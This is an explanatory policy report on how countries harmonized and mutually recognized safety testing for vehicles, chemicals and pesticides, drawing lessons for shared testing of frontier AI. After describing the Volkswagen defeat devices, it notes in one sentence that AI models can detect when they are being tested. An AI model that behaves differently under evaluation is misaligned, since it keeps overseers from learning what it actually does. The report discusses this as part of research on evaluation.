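# Harmonization of safety testing in chemicals, pharmaceuticals and vehicles as a precedent for frontier AI

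## What countries can share: test methods, data, approvals and decisions

International harmonization of safety testing means making countries' technical requirements or test methods the same, or at least compatible, so that a company does not have to prove a product's safety again in every country where the product is sold. Governments have gone furthest with this for vehicles, chemicals and medicines. The main regimes are a 1958 United Nations agreement on vehicles; the 1981 Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system for chemicals, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries; and the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), created in 1990 for medicines. Since 2023 governments have also begun testing the most capable AI models, and people who work on AI policy ask how much of the older experience applies to AI.

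A company that wants to sell a toy for two-year-olds in both the European Union and Japan must meet each market's requirement for a compression test, which presses on the toy with a set force. The force is 110 newtons in the EU and 114 in Japan, a difference of about the weight of a can of soup. The United States uses 111.3 newtons for toys for two-year-olds and 89 for toys for children under 18 months, and Canada requires no such test, according to the OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016). A toy that survives 114 newtons will presumably survive 110, so the Japanese result should be enough for the EU too, if European authorities are willing to consider it.

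That willingness is a separate problem from the rule itself. *Trade, Testing and Toasters*, a World Trade Organization working paper (McDaniels and Karttunen, 2016), describes a hypothetical toaster that faces identical technical regulations in two countries. One country regards toasters as low-risk and accepts the manufacturer's own declaration. The other has had serious household accidents because of its poor electrical wiring, and it wants its national laboratories to test samples. Both are doing conformity assessment, which is any procedure that shows a product meets a requirement, such as testing, inspection or certification. Repeating a test is not always wasteful, and the second country has a decent reason for its extra step, since its own laboratories know the local wiring best.

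Repeating tests for each country burdens companies, governments and laboratory animals. A company may have to learn each market's rules, adapt its product to them and prove compliance each time. One set of health and environmental studies for a new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million, and the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* estimates that a second country would refuse 35% of the data from the first if the two had no common system. Each government that reviews such a set spends nearly two person-years on it. By the same estimates, the common system spares 32,702 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals. These figures come largely from surveys in which the industries and governments concerned had to guess what would happen without the system, so they are better read as orders of magnitude than as measurements.

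Delays in approval also affect the people waiting for a product. When a pesticide is registered late, its maker can lose a full season's sales and its customers a season's use. At a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013), Carolyn Compton, then head of the Critical Path Institute, which develops standards for drug research, argued that differing national rules delay access to drugs and raise the cost of health care. She considered such differences medically and ethically suspect unless they have some scientific justification.

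Countries that want to cut these costs can share five separate things:

1. The test method: how much of a chemical to give an animal and for how long, or how hard to push on a car door. An OECD Test Guideline is a document that sets out one agreed method for testing a chemical.
2. The quality rules for the laboratory. For chemicals these are Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a quality system for planning, running, recording and archiving non-clinical safety studies, which government inspectors check. The OECD principles go down to the layout of storage areas and the cleaning and calibration of equipment.
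3. The resulting data. A regulator takes a study from abroad and does not ask for a new one.
4. The approval. A regulator accepts another country's approval or certificate as valid without repeating the check, which is called mutual recognition.
5. The rule for deciding what is safe enough: how much harm to bees, or how large a chance of injury, a country will put up with, and which benefits it will count on the other side.

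A regulator that accepts a foreign study still reads it, draws its own conclusions and may keep the product off the market. It gives up most of that freedom if it accepts a foreign approval instead.

These forms of sharing roughly depend on one another, because a regulator is unlikely to accept data from a laboratory it does not trust or a test it does not understand. But the order is loose. The toaster faced the same rule in both countries and still had to pass two different checks. Two governments may also keep different rules and recognize them as equivalent, meaning that they achieve the same end. The OECD gives organic food as an area where this tends to work. Harmonization does not always require identical wording either. Mike Ward of Health Canada, the country's health ministry, told the Institute of Medicine workshop that the American, European and Japanese pharmacopoeias, the official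 books of quality standards for drugs, differ in their texts but count as harmonized where their tests yield the same result. He added that agencies may reach different conclusions no matter how well they have harmonized their standards.

### One pesticide, two decisions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first registered sulfoxaflor, an insecticide for aphids and other crop pests, in 2013, according to *Sulfoxaflor*, the agency's page on the substance. Scientists from the EPA and its counterparts in Canada and Australia reviewed more than 400 studies and checked one another's evaluations, according to the EPA's reply to public comments that year, also titled *Sulfoxaflor*. The three agencies thus shared much of the work of interpreting the data, as well as the data itself. The EPA then carried out its own assessment of the risk to bees and made its own decision.

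The EU initially took a similar view. Ireland, which evaluated sulfoxaflor on the EU's behalf, found the risk to bees acceptable, and the EU approved the substance in 2015 on condition that the applicant send more information about bees. After reviewing that information, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) identified a high risk to honeybees and bumblebees from some field uses in 2019. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/686* (2022) then limited sulfoxaflor to permanent greenhouses because a risk to bees outdoors "cannot be excluded".

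The United States moved in the opposite direction. A federal appeals court had cancelled the first registration because data on bees were lacking, and the EPA issued a narrower one in 2016. In 2019, the year of the EFSA finding, the EPA restored uses on citrus, cotton and strawberries and added new ones, including corn and alfalfa. The EPA's page, updated in February 2026, still lists those outdoor uses.

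The two regulators reached different decisions on evidence that was not identical. The EU ran a separate review, and both sides received further bee studies after 2013. But part of the gap comes from what each regulator had to decide, and sharing data would not change that. American pesticide law forbids "unreasonable" harm to the environment and defines the word so that economic and social benefits count. The EPA accordingly cited growers who had lost up to half of certain crops and had few alternatives. The Commission cited no benefit to growers in its stated reasons.

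Even countries that share a decision rule can disagree. All EU member states apply the same pesticide law, yet views on the bee data differed during the European Commission's consultation. Two committees then failed to deliver an opinion on the greenhouse restriction, and the Commission adopted it without one.

Sulfoxaflor also illustrates the difference between hazard, which is the harm a substance can do, and risk, which is how likely that harm is at the actual exposure. The American label's warning that the product is "highly toxic to bees" describes a hazard. The EPA nevertheless finds a lower risk to pollinators than from registered alternatives, provided that farmers follow the label. Residues on leaves stay toxic to honeybees for three hours at most, and nobody may spray apples and similar fruit from three days before bloom until the petals have fallen. Both sides agree that sulfoxaflor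 kills bees, but American rules reduce exposure mainly through timing and dose, while European rules confine its use to greenhouses.

### One car door, two systems of proof

With cars, the gap is instead between the global regulation and the national standard. In November 2004 the United States voted for the world's first global technical regulation for vehicles, which covers door locks and latches, and in February 2007 it amended its own standard to match. The match was imperfect, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Door Locks and Door Retention Components* (2010), a later rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

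The trouble arose because the American text timed one test differently from the global regulation. In this test, two devices push sideways on a sliding door, each with a force that rises to 9,000 newtons, and the door must not come away from its frame. The global regulation specified how fast the devices should move, between 20 and 90 millimeters a minute. The American text instead limited the rise in force to 2,000 newtons a minute, so the test took at least four and a half minutes. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a carmakers' association, objected that metal keeps yielding for as long as the load lasts. In one of its trials, a loading device moved another 6 millimeters while the force stayed constant. A vehicle that met the global regulation abroad could therefore fail in the United States.

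The association, which had an obvious interest in a gentler test, asked for 30 seconds. NHTSA refused because it considered so short a test too lenient, but it conceded that its own version took longer than necessary. In February 2010, more than five years after the vote, it settled on 90 to 120 seconds, which its test data suggested was comparable to the global method.

Even if the two texts matched exactly, a European certificate would not be enough in the United States, because the two systems require different kinds of proof. Much of the world uses type approval, in which a government authority certifies before sale that the design of a vehicle or part meets a regulation. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that it complies and the government checks afterwards. NHTSA, the US regulator, tests products periodically but says it "does not approve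 or certify vehicles or items of equipment", so there is no American approval that a foreign one could replace.

NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* says self-certification spares companies the cost and time of government-mandated testing before sale. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, calls type approval "verify-but-trust" and the American system trust-but-verify, and reports that many carmakers find the American system more stringent. Lobbies tend to favor rules their members already meet, but the labels do reflect a real difference, since governments check vehicles before sale under type approval and afterward under self-certification.

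### What an agreement obliges a country to do

OECD Decisions are legally binding on member countries, while OECD Recommendations bind them only politically, in practice through peer pressure. A 1981 Decision requires members to accept each other's qualifying safety data. The list of information that a government should have before a new chemical goes on sale is a Recommendation, so members are not legally bound to require that information.

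The word "binding" can also mislead, since a treaty may bind a country to very little. When the United States voted for the door-latch regulation, the agreement required it to start its domestic process for adopting the text, but not to finish that process or to accept any foreign certificates. The content of a duty matters more than whether it is legal or political.

One practical advantage of softer instruments is that they do not require parliaments to rewrite their statutes. Ward, who had spent his career among drug regulators, told the Institute of Medicine workshop that "if we had to wait for laws to be harmonized, nothing would happen". Regulators can often align their technical requirements and review practices even when their laws differ. But this does not change anything the laws themselves settle, including how to weigh benefits against harm.

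### Why the question arises for AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a cyberattack. Companies run these tests themselves and also bring in outside evaluators, who often get days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). When several governments want to test the same model, its developer faces the same problem as the toy maker. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that AI companies will not want to hand over the same information repeatedly, or wait through many rounds of evaluation that yield the same evidence. It argues that the government institutes that test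 AI would have a standard if they agreed on the steps of a good evaluation and wrote them into their domestic rules. They don't have one yet, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds that the absence of standard evaluation methods makes safety evidence hard to verify or reproduce. Researchers are therefore looking to older industries for precedents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the rules on new chemicals and pesticides, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) examines medicines and aviation, where strict outside checks often came only after people had died. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also borrows a term from these industries, scoring countries partly on whether their accreditation bodies have signed mutual recognition arrangements. The OECD's trade analysts argue that countries cooperate more easily on new rules than on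 old ones, because the cost of changing a long-established regulation can cancel out the gains from agreeing, which is a reason to consider shared AI testing early.

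## Recognition of vehicle approvals, from 1958

Vehicle regulators built the first large system of this kind, and they began with one of the most demanding forms of sharing, recognizing each other's approvals. The United Nations had set up its Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in 1947 to help rebuild Europe and revive trade within it. That trade included cars, and each country could require its own tests of the same lamp or brake. Millard's *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024) dates the commission's working party on vehicles to 1952. Most people in the field call it WP.29, although its official name since 2000 has been the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations.

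On 20 March 1958, in Geneva, European governments concluded an agreement on approving vehicle equipment and parts. Its preamble states the aim of setting uniform conditions that "it will suffice" for a part to meet (*Overeenkomst betreffende het aannemen van eenvormige goedkeuringsvoorwaarden en de wederzijdse erkenning*, in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, 1959). A country could therefore keep its own rule as long as it also let in parts that met the shared one. The agreement took effect in June 1959 with France and Sweden as its first parties. Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both in the Eastern bloc, joined in 1960, according to the United Nations treaty record.

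WP.29 writes and updates the technical rules, now called UN Regulations. It meets three times a year, and six specialist groups prepare its decisions on subjects such as lighting, pollution and crash protection. Only governments vote, but industry does much of the drafting. Proposals on lamps come largely from a group of vehicle and lamp makers, testing laboratories and regulators that was founded in the same year as WP.29, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *International Automotive Lighting and Light-signalling Expert Group*. This arrangement gives governments expertise they would struggle to pay for and companies an early say in the tests they will have to pass.

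### How a headlamp is approved

The first Regulation, UNECE's *Regulation No 1*, covers headlamps with an asymmetrical dipped beam, which reaches further along the near side of the road than toward oncoming drivers. It has sections on the light the lamp must give, the discomfort it may cause, its markings and the checks on production. Under the agreement, a Regulation must state the test method and, where possible, should set performance requirements instead of prescribing a design.

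The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of a country that uses the Regulation, which need not be the manufacturer's own. The authority may leave the testing to a technical service, an organization it has assessed and designated. The technical service can be a laboratory in another country. *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide from the international carmakers' association OICA, explains that the service can also run the tests on the manufacturer's premises. A government certificate may therefore be based on measurements that a private firm took in the applicant's own laboratory.

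Before granting approval, the authority must also confirm that the factory can keep making lamps like the one that passed. It can inspect the factory, rely on an inspection by another country's authority, or accept a certificate that the manufacturer meets ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. The authority and the manufacturer then agree on a plan of regular tests during production, and the authority may return at any time to check how the manufacturer carries them out.

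The approved lamp carries a capital E and a number identifying the country that approved it. UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019) lists Germany as 1, France as 2, Italy as 3 and the Netherlands as 4. Cambodia, which joined in February 2026, received number 70. Under the current text of the agreement (United Nations, 2016), every other country that applies the Regulation must accept the lamp without "any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". A foreign regulator can ask the approving authority for the information behind its decision.

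### Choosing Regulations and voting on them

A country can join the agreement without committing to any particular Regulation. When Cambodia joined in 2026, it declared that it would not be bound by any Regulation for the time being, according to United Nations' *Cambodia* (2026). Mongolia made no declaration when it joined in April 2026, and United Nations' *Mongolia* (2026) records that all the Regulations therefore took effect there on the same day. Japan started with five Regulations in 1998, and Andorra with eight in 2023. The number of parties is therefore a poor guide to how many of them recognize a given approval.

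A country that applies a Regulation must accept valid UN approvals, but it may keep a national rule alongside the Regulation, accept parts built to American standards, or have no requirement of its own. A country that relies on self-certification can join on these terms. South Korea has done so, but the United States has not.

A new Regulation needs four-fifths of the votes cast by the parties present, and at least half of all parties must be represented. The EU casts the votes of its 27 member states, so it can block any Regulation, because overcoming 27 votes against would take 108 in favor and the agreement has only 62 parties. If more than a fifth of the parties object within six months after the vote, the Regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect for every party that has not opted out.

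The draft Regulation on fully automated driving is now going through this procedure. More than half of the parties voted on it in June 2026, all in favor, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United Nations (2026) sent the formal notice on 30 July, so the waiting period ends in late January 2027.

Amendments follow the same steps, but only the countries that apply the Regulation vote. The result binds all of them, including those that voted against. A country that finds an amendment unacceptable may stop applying the whole Regulation by giving a year's notice.

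### What a country can do about a bad product

Suppose Japanese inspectors find lamps with a French mark that dazzle oncoming drivers more than the Regulation allows. Japan must tell the French authority, which must ensure that the fault is corrected. Because the lamps fail a technical requirement, France must also warn all the other parties, and any of them may ban the lamps until the manufacturer has corrected them. If the manufacturer has not done so within three months, France must suspend or withdraw the approval. France can get three more months only if no other country that applies the Regulation objects. The deadline for faults in paperwork or markings is six months.

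These powers cover products that break the Regulation or differ from the approved sample. The agreement's articles give no similar right against a lamp that meets every requirement and still turns out to be dangerous. Japan would then have to persuade four-fifths of the voters to amend the Regulation, or give a year's notice and leave it. The procedure also relies heavily on the authority that granted the approval to investigate its own decision. The agreement provides for arbitration when countries dispute its meaning, but several parties, including Italy, South Korea and the EU, have declared that they are not bound by that clause.

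### From parts to whole vehicles

The agreement remained largely European for 37 years, until a 1995 revision opened it to countries elsewhere. Japan joined in 1998, Australia in 2000 and South Africa in 2001. The EU itself became a party in 1998 and later replaced more than 50 of its own vehicle directives with UN Regulations, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026). This change probably helped carmakers as much as the new members did, because one set of tests now served both the EU and UN systems.

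The next revision came into force 22 years later, in September 2017. Any one party could have stopped it by objecting. It raised the majority for new Regulations from two-thirds to four-fifths, allowed computer simulation in place of some physical tests, and created a route for approving new technology that does not fit an existing Regulation. It also let authorities issue approvals under older versions of a Regulation. Other countries may accept these but do not have to, so a manufacturer can count on recognition everywhere only if its product meets the latest version. This presumably helps countries whose industries cannot keep up with every amendment, but it makes the system less uniform.

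Before July 2018, countries recognized approvals of parts and systems, such as lamps and brakes, but not of complete vehicles. UN Regulation No. 0 took effect that month, sixty years after the original agreement, and created the International Whole Vehicle Type Approval, which combines the separate approvals into one for the entire car. The system is still incomplete in practice. A country must accept a whole-vehicle approval only if it is at the strictest level, and the list of Regulations that count toward it changes every year. In June 2026, the group in charge was still planning material to explain to manufacturers how to apply, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

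The system as a whole has kept growing, from 56 parties and 149 Regulations in 2019 to 62 parties and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Mongolia*, 184 Regulations by mid-2026. A shared database holds about 132,000 approvals, although only 22 authorities have uploaded any.

### The Volkswagen defeat devices

A regulator that accepts a foreign approval relies on the foreign test and on the authority that supervised it. Both proved unreliable in the Volkswagen diesel case, which became public in September 2015.

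At the time, a new car's exhaust test in the EU took place entirely in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. The pattern was public and never varied, so any laboratory could repeat the result and other countries could trust it. The fixed pattern also made the test easy to recognize. Volkswagen's engine software monitored signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, the software ran the emission controls in full. In ordinary driving it cut them back, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Both EU and American law already prohibited such software, known as a defeat device. Evaluators of AI now face a related problem with models that can detect when they are being tested.

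About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, roughly 8.5 million of them in the EU. Authorities in Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom had approved cars from the group's various brands, and the other member states had to let those cars in. The approvals came under EU law, not the 1958 Agreement, but the EU's recognition rule works in the same way, and the EU's emissions test drew on UN Regulation No. 83.

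Researchers who had no part in approving the cars made the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesel cars to be cleaner in the United States than in Europe because American limits were stricter, and it commissioned West Virginia University to measure the American cars' emissions on the road. In 2013 the university's engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on highways, in cities and in the hills around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below it. But both Volkswagens met the limit in a standard laboratory test in California.

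California's air regulator and the EPA spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain its cars' high emissions. Volkswagen offered technical excuses and recalled cars for a software update, but the regulators still measured high emissions afterward. The company admitted the deception only after the EPA made clear that it would not certify the next year's diesel models. The EPA's notice of violation in September 2015 covered about 482,000 cars and put their emissions at up to 40 times the limit.

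The EPA issues an emissions certificate before a model goes on sale rather than relying on self-certification, so this case does not show that the American practice of checking after sale works better. The EPA had certified these cars based on laboratory results, much as European authorities had. The outcome differed because of a road test that the software was not written to recognize, and because the regulator could keep the next year's cars off the market.

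Europe had less reason to be surprised, because the European Commission's own research center had reported in 2011 that modern diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit on the road. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that governments had failed to enforce the ban on defeat devices and that none of them had found Volkswagen's. The approval system weakened the incentive to be strict, since manufacturers could choose where to seek approval and paid the technical services that tested their cars. Germany's approval authority then accepted a corrective update that itself reduced one of the emission controls whenever the air was colder than 15°C or warmer than 33°C. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this was also, in principle, an illegal defeat device, because such temperatures are normal in much of Europe.

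The EU changed the test first. Since September 2017 new car models have also had to pass an emissions test on public roads, with portable instruments on board and no fixed pattern of speeds. The Commission had begun work on this in 2011, before the scandal, which hastened the reform. At first the law allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable instruments are less precise. The allowance has since fallen in stages, to 1.1 times the limit for new models from 2023. WP.29 turned the method into UN Regulation No. 168, so a road test in one country can now count in others.

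Under a second reform, which has applied since September 2020, each member state must test a sample of cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations, whichever country approved them. The Commission reviews the work of the national authorities, and it can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Member states still recognize each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can go on sale in all the others.

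## Laboratory fraud and the mutual acceptance of chemical test data, from 1976

Fraud at a test laboratory alarmed American regulators almost forty years before the Volkswagen case. The rules they wrote in response later gave countries a basis for accepting each other's chemical test data.

In the United States, companies test their own products and send the results to the government, and many pay a private laboratory to do the testing. The largest of these laboratories in the 1970s was Industrial Bio-Test (IBT), near Chicago. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT had carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all tests in the country's private laboratories. The two historians are not neutral, because they have served as expert witnesses against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, in lawsuits over PCBs, industrial chemicals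 once common in electrical equipment. But their account draws on sworn testimony, company memos and the record of a criminal trial.

IBT tested whether a chemical caused cancer by feeding it to rats for two years. Such a study is worthless unless the staff know which rat is which, what it ate and when it died. At IBT, wild rats got into the rooms, bred with escaped laboratory rats and chewed the feet of the caged ones. Staff left dead rats in their cages until the tissue was too decomposed to examine, and replaced others with live animals without recording the change. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, testified that nobody had recorded some of the rats' body weights, and that his superior, Paul Wright, filled the gaps with numbers he made up "out of his head".

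In 1975, IBT sent Monsanto a draft report that called one PCB mixture "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT's founder made the change.

In 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed inconsistent data in one IBT study and began to examine the others. The criminal case centered on an antibacterial agent that the FDA had approved for soap based on IBT's reports. Prosecutors charged that IBT had described a 24-month study although many of the animals had been in it for much less time, and that it had under-reported deaths. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials, including Wright, who had moved from Monsanto to IBT and back.

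The EPA told 235 companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests by Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT). The fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States, according to *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008). Many of those products then went through what the EPA called a lengthy retesting process.

The FDA proposed rules for laboratories in November 1976. Some commenters objected that the FDA had no legal authority to require internal inspectors or dictate which records a laboratory must keep, and that complying would be too expensive for small laboratories, according to extracts from the rule that POGO, a watchdog group, later sent to the agency. The FDA kept both requirements in the final Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, which it issued in December 1978 and which took effect in June 1979.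 The EPA adopted similar rules for pesticides and industrial chemicals in 1983.

### What Good Laboratory Practice requires

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) covers non-clinical studies, meaning safety tests that do not use human patients. The international version, an annex to the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), sets out how a laboratory must organize a study from start to finish.

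Before the work begins, management appoints a study director, who is responsible for the study and its final report. The director signs and dates a written study plan, which the American rules call a protocol. For a rat study, it specifies the strain and number of animals, the doses, the schedule of measurements and the statistical methods. Later changes to the plan require a signed amendment that gives the reason, and the director must also document any accidental departure from it. A laboratory that ends a two-year study after 18 months must therefore record that it did so.

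Staff must promptly record each observation, with the date and their signature or initials. These first records are the raw data. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the old one legible and explain the change, and a computer system must keep a full history of alterations. Someone like Wright could still invent body weights under these rules, but he would have to forge a dated entry for every weighing and make the forgeries agree with the records of feeding, illness and death.

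A quality assurance unit inside the laboratory checks the study, and its members may not take part in the study they check. They inspect work in progress, compare the final report with the raw data and sign a statement, printed in the report, that gives the dates of their inspections. But they answer to the laboratory's management, so they are not independent of the company that earns money from the study.

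After the study, the laboratory puts the plan, the raw data, the report, preserved tissue and samples of the chemical into an archive with restricted access. If the laboratory closes without a successor, the archive passes to the companies that paid for the studies. A regulator who doubts a study can therefore reconstruct it years later, which was impossible for much of IBT's work because the records had never existed.

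Government inspectors then check the laboratory. The FDA aims to inspect each one about every two years and normally visits commercial laboratories unannounced, according to its manual for these visits, *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025). Inspectors audit at least one finished study. They select animals, at first from the untreated group and the highest-dose group, and trace each one from its arrival to the final examination of its tissue under a microscope. If possible, they also go with staff to the archive to check that the records are where the index lists them.

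### Three agreements on accepting data

The FDA could inspect American laboratories, but it could hardly send inspectors to every foreign laboratory whose data it received. In 1978 the OECD formed an American-led expert group on good laboratory practice (GLP), which started from the FDA's proposed rules (OECD, 1998). OECD members adopted the group's principles on 12 May 1981, together with the Decision that created Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD).

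Under this Decision, if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to an OECD Test Guideline and GLP, the data "shall be accepted in other Member countries" for assessing the chemical. Countries validate and agree on the Test Guidelines, which now number more than 160, through a separate procedure. Each country still chooses which tests to require and how to interpret the results, but a Japanese regulator, for example, cannot demand a new rat study merely because the first was done in France.

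The 1981 Decision did not specify how the Japanese regulator would know that the French laboratory had followed GLP. The OECD issued a non-binding Recommendation on this in 1983 and replaced it in October 1989 with a binding act, the *Décision-Recommandation du Conseil sur le respect des principes de bonnes pratiques*. It requires countries to inspect their laboratories, audit individual studies and name an authority to do this work. In return, other countries must accept that authority's assurance that a study complied. Guidelines attached to the act add that inspectors should have no financial interest in the laboratory, the study or the company that paid for it. To protect trade secrets, the guidelines also allow only regulators, the laboratory and the study's sponsors to see an inspection report unless the authority removes confidential material, so outside scientists usually have to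 take the result on trust.

A third act, of November 1997, opened the system to countries outside the OECD. A newcomer first joins provisionally. It must immediately accept other countries' data, but they do not have to accept its data until three experts have visited and evaluated its inspection program. If the evaluation goes well, the OECD can invite the country to become a full adherent with the same rights and duties as a member. The newcomer has a strong reason to finish building its inspectorate, because its laboratories gain no automatic access to other markets otherwise. Either side can end the arrangement with a year's notice.

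Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand are full adherents to the mutual acceptance system. With the OECD's 38 members, they bring the total to 45 countries, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*. China is not among them, although growth in its chemical industry is helping to shrink the OECD's share of world production.

As with the vehicle agreement, participants accept less from each other than their number suggests. A country has to accept another's data only if the OECD has evaluated the other's inspection program, and the OECD has not evaluated the programs of all its own members. The duty also covers only the products that a program inspects, so countries may refuse cosmetics studies from a country whose inspectors do not cover cosmetics. Argentina's full adherence, for example, does not extend to medicines, according to the OECD's list of national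 programs.

### How countries check each other's inspectors

The three acts set no fine for a country that breaks them. In practice, the system depends on countries examining one another. About every ten years, a team of inspectors from other countries visits each national program to evaluate it. A working party of all the participants then discusses the results and agrees on conclusions and recommendations, according to the OECD. After a bad evaluation, a country could lose its standing, and with it the guarantee that foreign regulators will accept its laboratories' studies.

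Visits are ten years apart, so a regulator can also ask the authority in a laboratory's country to inspect the laboratory or audit a particular study whenever it has good reason. Before MAD, a government that doubted a foreign study had to send its own inspectors abroad. Asking the local authority saves travel, but the regulator then relies on the same authority that certified the laboratory, much as Japan would depend on the French authority to investigate a faulty French headlamp.

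The OECD also relies on companies to report problems. It encourages them to report any country that rejects a study done under MAD, and it runs a password-protected site where they can describe differences in how countries apply GLP. Companies have a strong incentive to report a wrongful rejection, because they may have to run a new study, but no similar incentive to report a regulator for accepting a bad study. Their reports are therefore much more likely to reveal that a regulator is too strict than that it is too lenient.

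A case in Germany raised questions about how well the inspections worked. German inspectors had certified the Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT), a Hamburg company that tested chemicals and medicines for others, as complying with GLP. Regulators had used its studies, including some in the EU's review of the weedkiller glyphosate. In October 2019 the campaign groups Soko Tierschutz and Cruelty Free International published an undercover worker's footage of injured and bleeding animals at LPT's site outside the city. Former employees then alleged that LPT had also manipulated study results. Prosecutors opened an investigation, and the authorities closed the site in early 2020.

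The former employees' allegations are weaker evidence than the convictions in the IBT case, and poor treatment of animals does not by itself prove false data. But the case shows a weakness in how inspections work. Inspectors look at a sample of studies and mostly compare records with one another, so they can miss a falsehood that staff have repeated in every record. As with Volkswagen, people outside the approval system raised the alarm. Mutual acceptance makes such a failure more serious, because a false study that one country's inspectors miss can reach dozens of regulators who have agreed not to repeat it.

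### What the system saves

The OECD estimated in *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) that its chemical safety program produces net savings of about €309 million a year, nearly all of them from tests that companies do not have to repeat.

| Source of the saving | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests not repeated | 206.9 |
| Tests of biocides, such as disinfectants, not repeated | 61.3 |
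| Tests of new industrial chemicals not repeated | 44.7 |
| Tests of existing chemicals not repeated | 0.8 |
| Common formats for pesticide dossiers and reviews | 4.2 |
| Total before costs | 317.9 |

The pesticide line is the easiest to reconstruct. By the OECD's figures, each additional country that accepts a full set of studies saves the company from repeating 35% of €21.5 million worth of tests, or €7.525 million. The estimated annual saving of €206.9 million therefore implies about 27.5 avoided repeats a year. That would fit, for example, eleven new ingredients each sold in two or three additional countries.

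The 35% is the least certain number in this calculation. Like the 30% that the OECD uses for industrial chemicals, it is an estimate based on surveys of industries that benefit from MAD and have an interest in showing its worth. But even if the true rates were only a tenth as high, companies would still avoid about €31 million of testing a year, more than three times what the program costs.

Those costs are €8.8 million in the 2019 publication. A later OECD case study gives both that figure and €8.4 million because it uses two different amounts for what countries spend on taking part, but the difference changes the net savings by less than 0.2%. A more important limitation is that the costs cover the OECD's staff and the work of preparing for and attending its meetings, but not the salaries of national inspectors or the time laboratories spend on GLP records. Some of the omitted spending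 would exist without MAD, because countries would probably have written their own GLP rules.

The estimate also leaves out some benefits, such as avoiding the sales that companies would lose to delays. Industry sources put those losses at about the cost of the repeated tests. It also excludes medicines, whose animal studies often fall under MAD. A regulator that starts from another country's review of a pesticide saves about one person-year, or 52% of the work.

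According to the OECD, net savings grew by 75% between its 2010 and 2019 reports. Much of that growth comes from including biocides, which the earlier report left out. Without biocides, the increase is about 40%, which the OECD attributes to more countries taking part.

### Good records and good science

A laboratory can follow GLP fully and still use a test that cannot detect the relevant harm. Myers and colleagues made this argument in a 2008 article about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics and can linings that imitates estrogen. The European Food Safety Authority and, in a draft decision, the FDA had judged BPA safe at the levels people normally encounter. Both relied mainly on two industry-funded GLP studies that found no harm at low doses, and gave little weight to hundreds of academic and government studies, many of which reported harm.

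According to Myers and colleagues, GLP does not address the quality of a study's design, the skill of the technicians or the sensitivity of the measurements. Their best evidence comes from two earlier GLP studies of BPA. In both, researchers gave some of the animals a potent synthetic estrogen as a positive control, a substance already known to cause the effect, to confirm that the test could detect it. The estrogen had no effect. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program therefore considered both studies unusable, although the laboratories had kept their records as GLP requires.

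In one of the two studies that the regulators favored, the mice responded to natural estrogen only at doses of around 100 micrograms or more per kilogram of body weight a day. BPA is often about a thousand times weaker, so Myers and colleagues concluded that these mice could not have revealed any effect of BPA at doses below at least 10 milligrams, far above human exposure. They also noticed that the prostates of the untreated mice weighed more than 70 milligrams, compared with about 40 in other laboratories, and suspected that the technicians had weighed surrounding tissue as well.

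Some of their objections are weaker than others. They criticize the GLP studies for using too many animals, more than 8,000 rats in one case. That may be a fair complaint about animal welfare, but it is no reason to distrust a negative result, because larger groups make small effects easier to detect.

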